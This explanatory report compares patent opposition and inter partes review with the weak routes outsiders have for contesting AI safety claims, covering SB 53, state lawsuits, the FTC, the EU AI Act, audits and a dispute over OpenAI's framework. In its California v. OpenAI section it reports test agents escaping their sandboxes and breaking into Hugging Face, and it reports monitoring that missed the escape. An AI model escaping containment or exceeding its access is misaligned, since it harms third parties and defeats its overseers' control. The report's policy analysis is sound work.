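# Third-party challenge procedures for published AI safety and capability claims

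## What a challenge procedure is, and how patents are challenged

A challenge procedure is a formal process in which an outsider contests a published statement and a decision-maker must give a reasoned ruling on it. Patent offices have run such procedures for decades. A company that thinks a rival's patent should never have been granted can ask the office to cancel it, and the office must respond. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also publish statements about what their models can do and how safe they are, and other people rely on these statements. An outsider who thinks one of them is false has no comparable procedure for contesting it.

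Suppose a developer releases a model and writes that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with making a nerve agent. A university chemist tries several hundred differently worded requests and gets answers that seem usable to a fifth of them. She can write to the developer, post her results or call a journalist. The developer can reply that she tested an old version, quietly fix the fault or do nothing. She may also be wrong, because the answers might contain errors that would stop them from working. But nobody has a duty to find out who is right and explain why, so a customer or minister who needs to know has only two competing claims.

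### Published claims and the existing ways to dispute them

A published claim is a statement by a developer, open to the public, about a model's capabilities, its safeguards, its risk or the developer's compliance with its own rules. Many such claims appear in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to give test results and safety findings. Others appear in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Compliance claims usually refer back to a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. One invented example of each kind:

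- Capability: "The model cannot break into a well-defended company network without human help."
- Safeguard: "Our filters block at least 99% of requests for help with making a nerve agent."
- Risk: "The chance that this model causes a catastrophe through our own internal use of it is very low."
- Compliance: "Before release we completed every test that our safety framework requires."

Each of these claims takes different evidence to refute. One well-documented break-in would refute the capability claim. Refuting the safeguard claim takes a sample of requests, because a single answered request is consistent with a 99% block rate. The compliance claim depends on the company's internal records. The risk claim is the hardest to settle, because people can agree on all the test results and still disagree about what "very low" means.

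Outsiders already have several ways to press a developer, but none is a challenge in the sense used here. In an audit, an appointed reviewer may see far more than any outsider, including unreleased models. However, the developer or a regulator chooses what the reviewer examines, so the chemist cannot require a review of her nerve-agent result. A complaint to an authority lets her choose the subject, but the authority generally decides whether to open a case, and it may close the case without telling her what it thought of her evidence.

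A lawsuit can end in a reasoned judgment, but the court usually asks first what injury the claimant suffered. It then decides whether the developer broke a law or a contract, which is a different question from whether a sentence in a system card is true. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report faults. The company writes the rules and judges the reports, so it can pay the chemist and repair the filter without correcting the 99% figure on its website.

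### Patent claims, and why offices grant them after a limited check

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years. The claims are the numbered sentences at the end of the patent that define what the owner controls. Claim 1 of an imaginary patent might cover "a drinking cup with a lid and a valve that closes when the cup tips over". Claim 2 might cover the cup of claim 1 with a valve made of silicone. If somebody finds an old catalogue that shows a lidded cup with a cork valve that closes when the cup tips over, claim 1 is invalid, but claim 2 may still be valid.

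A patent claim defines the boundary of what the patent protects, whereas a developer's claim asserts a fact. But a patent claim is valid only if certain facts hold, chiefly that nobody had made the invention public before the application and that the invention was not obvious to a person skilled in the field (known in Europe as "inventive step"). Challengers dispute these facts, which makes patent disputes similar enough to disputes about AI claims to compare the two.

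Examiners check the same facts before they grant a patent, but the check has limits. In principle, they must compare the invention with everything ever made public, known as the prior art, which includes theses, trade catalogues and conference slides in every language. They also hear mostly from the applicant. To see how well examination works, the European Patent Office (EPO) audits a random sample of the patents it is about to grant. According to its quality report for 2025, 88.8% of the files audited that year had no finding that affected validity. The other 11.2% had a fault serious enough to put at least part of the patent in doubt. The EPO can correct the sampled files before grant, but patents outside the sample are granted with any faults they have.

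The usual argument against having patent offices search for longer is that most patents matter little to anyone but their owners. Opponents contested only 2.1% of European patents in 2025, so nearly all the extra time would go to patents that nobody was going to contest. A rival with money at stake will search hard for evidence against the few patents it cares about, and may already have a document that the office never found. The European Patent Academy's *Opposition procedure* (2025), a training guide from the EPO, lists such new information among the benefits of letting outsiders contest patents after grant. One weakness of the argument is that a bad patent can also go uncontested because the small firms it frightens cannot afford to challenge it.

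### Opposition at the European Patent Office

Once the European Patent Office (EPO) grants a patent, it normally has no further role, and the patent becomes a bundle of national patents under the jurisdiction of the individual states. Opposition is an exception, according to the EPO's *Opposition procedure*, because for a limited time one central action can revoke the whole bundle. A successful opposition revokes the patent retroactively in every state it covered, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization's handbook *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*.

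The first step is to file a notice of opposition. Under Article 99 of the EPO's *European Patent Convention*, any person may do this within nine months of the publication of the grant, but the notice has no effect until the opponent pays the fee. The fee has been €880 since 1 April 2026, under the EPO's *Rules relating to Fees* (2026). The EPO does not extend the nine-month deadline, and an opponent who misses it cannot remedy this later.

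The opponent must choose from a closed list of grounds. One is that the invention was not patentable, because it was not new, lacked an inventive step, had no industrial use or fell into an excluded category. The opponent can also argue that the patent covers more than the original application disclosed, or that it does not describe the invention clearly and completely enough. Vague wording in the claims is not a ground. The division hearing the case examines the clarity of claims only if the owner amends them, and then only for problems the amendment introduced.

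The notice has to give the facts, evidence and arguments for at least one ground, or the EPO rejects it as inadmissible. This check is about form and completeness, so an opponent doesn't have to show at this stage that it is likely to win.

The opposition division, a panel of three technically qualified examiners, then takes over. It can add a legally qualified member, and its chair is never the person who chaired the division that granted the patent. If several people have opposed the same patent, the division hears them together. The owner has four months to reply and may defend the patent as it stands, propose narrower claims, or do both, with a series of fallback versions in case the first fails. An owner who does not reply does not lose automatically, because the division still examines the opposition. It generally considers only the parts of the patent that the opponent has challenged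 and the grounds the opponent has raised, though it may exceptionally raise a further ground that looks serious on its face.

Any party can insist on a hearing. According to a notice from the EPO (2016), the division summons the parties, as a rule at least six months ahead, and sends them a provisional, non-binding opinion with the points it wants to discuss. Each side thus learns the division's initial view while there is still time to respond. The summons also sets a final date for submissions, normally two months before the hearing. The division admits later evidence only if it appears relevant enough to affect the outcome. The hearing is public, and the documents in the file normally are too.

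The chair usually announces the result at the end of the hearing, and written reasons follow. The division can revoke the patent, reject the opposition, or maintain the patent in amended form. Each side generally pays its own costs, so the owner usually pays to answer even a wholly unfounded opposition. The division can shift costs onto a party that has acted irresponsibly or maliciously, but it rarely considers doing so. If the opponent withdraws, the division may continue the case on its own, and it does so when the work is already complete and the patent appears unable to survive unamended.

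A standard opposition took 19.1 months on average in 2025, against a target of 18, and the EPO finished 51.6% of its cases within the target. The average leaves out cases with more than one opponent and cases with repeated or postponed hearings, so the most heavily contested cases probably take longer.

The loser can appeal to the EPO's Boards of Appeal. Mathys & Squire's *Standard Procedure for European Patent Opposition* (2025), a law firm's chart of the process, gives two months for the notice of appeal and four months from the written decision for the full grounds. The appeal fee is €2,925, or €2,015 for parties who qualify for a reduction. After the appeal, a party can petition the Enlarged Board of Appeal, for a fee of €3,570, to set the decision aside and send the case back. Appeals are common enough that anyone planning a case has to treat one as likely. The EPO says around 42% of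 opposition decisions are appealed, although its own long-term averages, 63 appeals for every 119 opposed patents, imply slightly more than half.

### Inter partes review in the United States

Inter partes review (IPR) is a procedure in which someone other than a patent's owner asks the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel claims in the patent. Congress created it in the America Invents Act, and it began in September 2012. Judges on the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the office, hear the cases.

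The grounds are much narrower than in Europe. Under the U.S. Code's *Inter Partes Review* (2012) chapter, a petitioner may argue only that a claim was not new or was obvious, and may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications as prior art. The EPO hears witnesses, so a challenge there could rest on someone's memory of seeing the cup in a shop ten years earlier, but an IPR could not.

An opponent in Europe must act within nine months of grant, whereas a US petitioner seeking IPR must wait until those nine months are over and can then file years later. During the first nine months, the United States offers post-grant review, which, according to the USPTO's summary, allows a wider range of grounds but requires the petitioner to show at the outset that at least one claim is more likely than not unpatentable. A company that the patent owner has sued for infringement must file any IPR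 petition within one year of receiving the complaint.

The petition contains most of the petitioner's case. It identifies each contested claim, the grounds against it and the evidence, including copies of the publications and any expert statements. It also names every real party in interest, meaning the person or company on whose behalf the challenge is brought. The limit is 14,000 words, according to the USPTO's answers to common questions.

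Petitioners also need a good deal of money. The eCFR's *§ 42.15 Fees* (2026), the online text of the federal rule, sets a request fee of $23,750 and a trial-stage fee of $28,125, both due on filing. A petition against up to 20 claims therefore costs $51,875, about fifty times the European fee. Each additional claim adds $1,410, so a petition against 30 claims costs $65,975 before legal and expert fees.

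The owner then has three months to file an optional preliminary response arguing that no trial should take place, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2021). Within another three months, the patent office decides on institution, its term for letting a petition go to trial. (For an AI procedure, "admission" is a plainer word.) The office may institute only if the petition and any response show a reasonable likelihood that the petitioner would win on at least one contested claim. It may also refuse for other reasons, and nobody can appeal the decision. Since October 2025, the office has twice changed who makes this decision, most recently in a November 2026 memorandum, *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026).

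This gate is the largest structural difference between the two systems. Someone who files a complete opposition on time and pays €880 will get a ruling on the merits unless the case ends early, while someone who files a complete IPR petition and pays $51,875 is only assured of a ruling on whether there will be a trial. Under the definition at the start of this section, only petitions that pass the gate lead to a full challenge.

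The trial resembles ordinary litigation on a smaller scale. The owner files a full response with its own evidence, the petitioner replies, and each side can question the other's witnesses under oath. Without needing permission, the owner may file one motion to cancel a contested claim or substitute a reasonable number of new ones that are no broader than the originals. Either side can have an oral hearing. The petitioner carries the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35*, the parties can also settle, and if no petitioner remains, the board may end the case or decide it anyway.

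If the case continues, the board must issue a final written decision on every contested claim within one year of institution. The office can extend that deadline by up to six months for good cause. A case therefore takes about 18 months from petition to decision, or up to about 24 with an extension. Once the time for appeal has passed, the office publishes a certificate that cancels the claims found unpatentable and confirms those found patentable.

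A dissatisfied party may appeal, and the unofficial *Proceedings guide* names the court as the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. After a final written decision, a petitioner who loses also faces estoppel, which bars it from challenging the same claim again, before the office or in court, on any ground that it raised or reasonably could have raised in the IPR. Estoppel does not apply to a petitioner who settles before the board has decided the merits.

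Petitioners filed 355 IPR petitions in the nine months to June 2026, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). The EPO closed about 2,900 oppositions in 2025. The difference in fees may explain part of the gap, but the two systems also differ in how challenges are screened, the grounds allowed and the patents themselves, so these totals cannot show how much of the gap comes from the fee.

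### How far the comparison with AI claims holds

Patents are a useful comparison because a patent applicant, like an AI developer, writes claims in its own interest and with better information than anyone else. The patent office lets a claim stand after a check that everyone knows is incomplete. Other people then rely on the claim, and a few of them know something the office did not. A developer writing a system card is in much the same position as the applicant, and a chemist who has tested the model with several hundred requests is like a rival who has an old catalogue showing the invention. No regulator could verify every sentence that every developer publishes, so there is a case for putting effort into the sentences that a knowledgeable person is prepared to dispute.

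The designers of the two patent systems also made opposite choices on several questions that the designer of an AI challenge procedure has to answer, such as how much to charge for filing and whether to screen challenges before a full review. Both systems have years of public records of the results.

Patent challengers have a stronger motive than the chemist does. A patent can keep a competitor out of a market, so the competitor has a reason to spend $51,875 or far more to get rid of it. Often the two sides are already in court. The EPO speeds up oppositions when it learns of a parallel infringement case, and the one-year deadline in the United States applies only to companies that the patent owner has sued. If the chemist wins, she gets a corrected sentence. She bears the whole cost, while the benefit is spread across the public in amounts too small for most people to notice. A procedure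 that copied the patent offices' rules could therefore be fair and still receive almost no cases.

The text of a patent claim is also stable. The office publishes a definitive version, and the owner can change it only through a formal step that leaves a public record. An AI developer can edit a web page at any time, or change the model without changing the page, so that a sentence that was true in March is false in May. Timing differs too. A 19-month dispute is tolerable for a right that may last 20 years, but many AI models have a successor within a year. A ruling on the European or American timetable would often describe a product that the developer had already replaced, and the claim might be out of date even before the nine-month filing window closed.

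Patent challenges and AI challenges also differ in whether the evidence is public. An IPR petitioner works from patents and printed publications, which are public almost by definition. The evidence for an AI safety claim may consist of internal test logs, unreleased versions of a model, or sets of dangerous questions that the developer has good reason to withhold. The chemist has more access than most challengers because she can query the released product, but she still cannot see which requests the developer used to reach 99%, or what it counted as a block. Patent procedure has some tools for handling evidence that isn't already public. The EPO hears witnesses and will extend a deadline for a party that needs to run experiments, and the US board can issue protective orders for confidential material. But those tools deal with exceptions, and private evidence would be the ordinary case for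 AI claims.

Publishing a safety claim can be voluntary, as applying for a patent is. A patent applicant, however, gets a valuable right in exchange for publishing and accepting the risk of a challenge. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety claim gets some goodwill. If each precise sentence exposes it to a formal dispute, it may write vaguer sentences, or fewer of them. A law that requires developers to publish removes part of this problem, but they would still have some choice about how much to state in terms that anyone could test.

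The last difference is that a patent office examines an application before granting a patent, while most AI safety claims reach the public without any office having approved them. Even an incomplete examination leaves a file with a search report, objections and the applicant's answers, and a challenger can start from there. Patent challengers can also draw on decades of decisions about what counts as new or obvious, but there is no case law on what counts as "very low risk". The people who ruled on the chemist's challenge would often be the first independent body to examine the claim.

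## How outsiders can contest AI safety claims today

The chemist who got usable nerve-agent answers from a model can take her evidence to a state attorney general, a federal agency or a European regulator. She can also sue if she can show that she lost money. She cares whether any of these bodies has to respond, and whether the response would settle if the developer's 99% figure is true.

### California's SB 53

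California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law that comes closest to addressing her problem. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

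California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Whenever the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, also bars every company that develops frontier models from making "materially false or misleading" statements on two subjects: the catastrophic risks those models pose and the company's handling of those risks. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework.

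This ban has two limits. The first is that it covers only false claims about "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The nerve-agent figure probably qualifies, but a false claim that a model diagnoses skin cancer as well as a dermatologist does not, even if many patients rely on it.

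The other limit is an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the developer got its 99% from an honest test on 2,000 requests that it had reason to think were representative, and the chemist's rewordings show that the real figure is nearer 80%. The published number is wrong, but the developer has not broken the law. A court could rule for the developer without requiring it to remove the number from its website.

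Outsiders cannot sue for penalties under California's AI safety law. Under the penalty section, printed in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026), a violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework in Fortune (2026). The group could publicise its allegation but could not sue for the penalty.

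SB 53 gives members of the public two channels, but neither leads to a ruling. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but have no stated duty to reply. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from anyone. It must review reports from developers, but only "may" review those from the public. Most incidents on the statutory list involve actual death, injury or catastrophic damage, so an inflated figure in a system card would not count. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

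Certain employees are in a better position than outsiders. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Employees can also sue to enforce their whistleblower protections, although Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal news site, notes that they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees.

Legislators weakened the bill to meet objections. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill passed.

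### California v. OpenAI

The first big case in California over a developer's safety assurances relies mainly on older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his complaint cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, but not SB 53.

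The case arose from a cyberattack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI had misled its customers and the public with several assurances:

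- that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight;
- that it had appropriate safeguards in place throughout development;
- that it monitored its models robustly;
- that its sandboxes, the sealed environments for testing, were strong enough to keep the models from breaking out and doing damage.

Against these, Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

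OpenAI's public response so far has focused on what it has done since the attack. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to technical and independent reports the company had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. None of this addresses whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true when it made them. OpenAI will have to answer that in court, but the case has barely begun and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

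The evidence in the case would have been very hard for an outsider to get. OpenAI told Bonta's investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It had disclosed only 27 publicly, so a researcher working from public documents would have found at most a third of them. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered even his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

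If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to stop the practices, pay back money and give up profits. It can also impose a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. A defendant would need 400 violations to owe as much as SB 53 allows for a single violation, so the total penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. The parties may also settle without any finding on whether the assurances were false.

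Other states have used their consumer laws similarly. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). There too, an elected official with other priorities decided whether to sue, and a private person with good evidence could only try to interest the office in it.

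### The nonprofits' suit and the problem of standing

Private parties can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits used it in the same court to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

Bonta argues that OpenAI's reassurances were misleading, while the nonprofits mostly argue that the companies' warnings are correct. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits' lawyers at Platkin LLP quote executives on the chance of catastrophe and then write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The nonprofits argue that a company acts unlawfully if it keeps building a product that it believes might cause a disaster and that it cannot reliably control. They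 want the court to prohibit the defendants from developing or deploying any more AI models. A judge could rule on the case without deciding whether any particular safety claim was accurate.

Before a court considers the merits, the nonprofits must show standing, meaning that they are entitled to sue. California voters tightened this rule in 2004 with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and lost money or property because of the unfair practice. An attorney general need not show either. The nonprofits did not buy a defective product, so they allege that advancing AI has forced them to redirect resources from work they had planned, as Dino (2026) explains in *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*.

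The nonprofits have some authority for this. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided the work is not simply preparation for the lawsuit. The doctors' association had spent its time on one insurer's policy. The nonprofits' task looks harder because they have to trace their costs to five companies and to a danger that lies largely in the future.

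The chemist would probably do worse than either. She has no organisation whose mission the 99% claim disrupts. If she had paid for a subscription because of the claim, she might argue that she lost that money, but a researcher who subscribes to test a claim can hardly say that she relied on it. A private plaintiff who meets these requirements can win an injunction or restitution under this law, but not damages or civil penalties.

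As of 13 November, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI incidents.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices nationwide under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone. An honest but wrong safety figure, which SB 53 may excuse, can therefore be deceptive by the FTC's standard.

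The FTC has already used this power against a numerical claim about AI capability. In 2025 it accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general text. Workado agreed to an order barring it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A challenge to a figure in a system card would be less certain to succeed, because the FTC would have to show that the figure mattered to consumers, and many readers of system cards are researchers, governments and business customers.

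In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Such an investigation may end in a complaint, a settlement or no action.

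Anyone can send the FTC a report, but outsiders can't force the agency to act, and they can't bring a section 5 case themselves. If the FTC acts, its main remedy is an order to stop, and civil penalties usually follow only if the company later breaks that order.

### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives outsiders something closer to a formal right to complain. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require the authority to give the complainant a reasoned decision.

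The EU's AI Act gives people who complain about AI weaker rights than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people who complain about misuse of their data. Under the GDPR, the authority must tell the person how their case is progressing and how it ends, and a person who hears nothing for three months can go to court. The AI Act has no matching provision.

Complaints about the models behind products such as ChatGPT face a further difficulty. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the Act's rules on these general-purpose models, so a national authority that receives the chemist's complaint cannot apply those rules itself. The Act sets out two ways to prompt action by the Commission.

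Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build someone else's model into their own AI systems, the right to lodge a complaint. The complaint must set out the facts, the provisions at issue and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The chemist has no such right, but a hospital software firm whose product runs on the chemist's model does, though it might hesitate to accuse a supplier it depends on.

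Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets the scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, send the office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. An outsider could try to persuade the panel's members to send an alert, but can't require them to send one.

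After an alert, the Commission can decide whether to investigate. It can demand documents, test the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

All three articles are about infringements or risks, and the Act, unlike SB 53, has no general ban on false public statements about a model. The chemist would therefore have to present her evidence as a sign that the developer had failed in another duty, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Commission could then order a better filter without ruling on the 99% claim.

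### The audit laws of 2026

In 2026, legislators in several US states worked on a different remedy, independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the best-known argument for them. It proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using deep, secure access to non-public information, which in the chemist's case would include the requests behind the 99% figure.

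Illinois has gone furthest. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an overview by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws. The law also regulates auditors' access and the retention and publication of audit results. California passed two laws that prepare for audits. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards for the organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from conducting or offering an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how to license auditors.

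The coalition's overview mentions no right in any of these laws for an outsider to contest an audit's conclusions or have a particular claim examined. A 2025 version of AB 1405 did include a way for the public to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The chemist could use such a channel if an auditor had taken a bribe or skipped tests it claimed to have run, but not if a careful auditor had never thought of her rewordings.

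Audits might still serve outsiders if auditors had to consider evidence that others sent in. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have structured opportunities to correct an auditor's factual errors, but none of their eight design principles gives a similar opportunity to third parties with contrary evidence. They note that findings can go stale within days or weeks as a model changes, and they recommend fresh reviews after new releases or serious incidents. A well-supported challenge from an outsider could also trigger a review.

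Congress may add a federal audit duty through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan House bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it supported parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Congress had not passed comprehensive AI legislation by 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). An audit duty alone would give outsiders no more say than the state laws do.

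### The AlphaChip dispute

Scientists contest claims by publishing rebuttals and asking journals to correct the record. The longest-running dispute of this kind over an AI capability claim concerns a Google system for designing computer chips.

In June 2021, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They reported that their AI method, later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's components in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those of human engineers on all key measures. Google used the method in designing its own AI chips.

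Critics inside and outside Google doubted the comparison. In 2022 Google declined to publish a critical paper by some of its own researchers. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They had rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released, and they found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system on earlier chip designs, as Google had, and had used far less computing power.

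Nature's editors attached a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that its performance claims were in question and that they were investigating. A year later they had removed the note and published an addendum in which the authors described their method further. The editors did not publish a decision answering each of the critics' objections. In November 2024 the computer scientist Igor Markov published another critique in Communications of the ACM, and Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, published a rebuttal, *That Chip Has Sailed*. By then the dispute had lasted more than three years, about twice as long as an average European patent opposition.

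An experiment could have resolved much of the dispute by running both methods on the same chips, with the pre-training and computing power the original authors considered necessary, and having a neutral party score the results. But nobody had the authority to order one. Nature could correct or retract its own article, but it could not make Google hand over confidential chip designs or make the critics accept test conditions. Nature also had no deadline. Both sides were experts, and the subject was much easier to measure than the risk of a catastrophe.

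### What each route offers

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Must the outsider get a ruling? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Court | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| State suit under the Unfair Competition Law (*California v. OpenAI*, pending) | Attorney General, among other public prosecutors | Court | No | Injunction, restitution, $2,500 per violation |
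| Private suit under the same law (the nonprofits' case, pending) | Anyone who lost money or property through the practice | Court | Yes, but it may concern only standing | Injunction, restitution |
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC, though anyone may send a report | FTC or court | No | Order to stop; penalties mainly for breaking it |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | National authority | No | Corrective measures or fines, if the authority acts |
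| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Downstream providers | European Commission | No | Model tests, restrictions, recall, fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Scientific panel | European Commission | No | As under Article 89 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody outside: audits are annual | Auditor | No | Published audit results |
| Scientific journal | Anyone | Editors | No | Correction or retraction of the article |

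Outsiders can force a decision only through a private lawsuit, and only if they can show a financial loss. The chemist wants to know whether the filter blocks 99% of requests but has lost no money, so the chemist cannot require anyone to check.

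## Choosing which claims can be challenged and fixing their wording

The Midas Project's complaint of February 2026 was mostly about what a rule meant. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, which it had not done with any earlier model. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

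OpenAI's safety framework links that rating to safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

### Two readings of one rule

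The rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column lists "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment, which means heavy use inside OpenAI. The Midas Project read this literally and concluded that the safeguards were required because the model had High capability.

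OpenAI relied on the neighbouring column's explanation of the danger, which describes models that could get round the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI read this to mean that the safeguards are required only when a model has both capabilities.

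Each side can find support elsewhere in the framework. A second table lists a misalignment report as a possible response when an autonomous model also has High capability in a tracked area, which fits OpenAI's two-part test. But a third table includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. That suggests a model without autonomy still needs a report, in which OpenAI would make that argument.

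In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an account from the Midas Project's side, that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, agreed with Calvin.

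OpenAI has independent support on this point. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies and was otherwise a harsh critic of OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards, and that the framework was unclear about the role of autonomy. He published this in April 2025, on the day the framework came out and ten months before the dispute.

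Which facts mattered depended on how the rule was read. If OpenAI's reading was right, someone had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said the model had shown none, citing proxy tests and its experts' judgment. It also admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The system card also contains some evidence for the critics. US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours, although that falls short of carrying out an attack unaided.

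If the Midas Project was right about the rule, none of this mattered, and OpenAI had already conceded much of the case. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. After a ruling on the meaning of one table row, either the dispute would have been nearly over or both sides would have known which evidence to collect.

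California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*).

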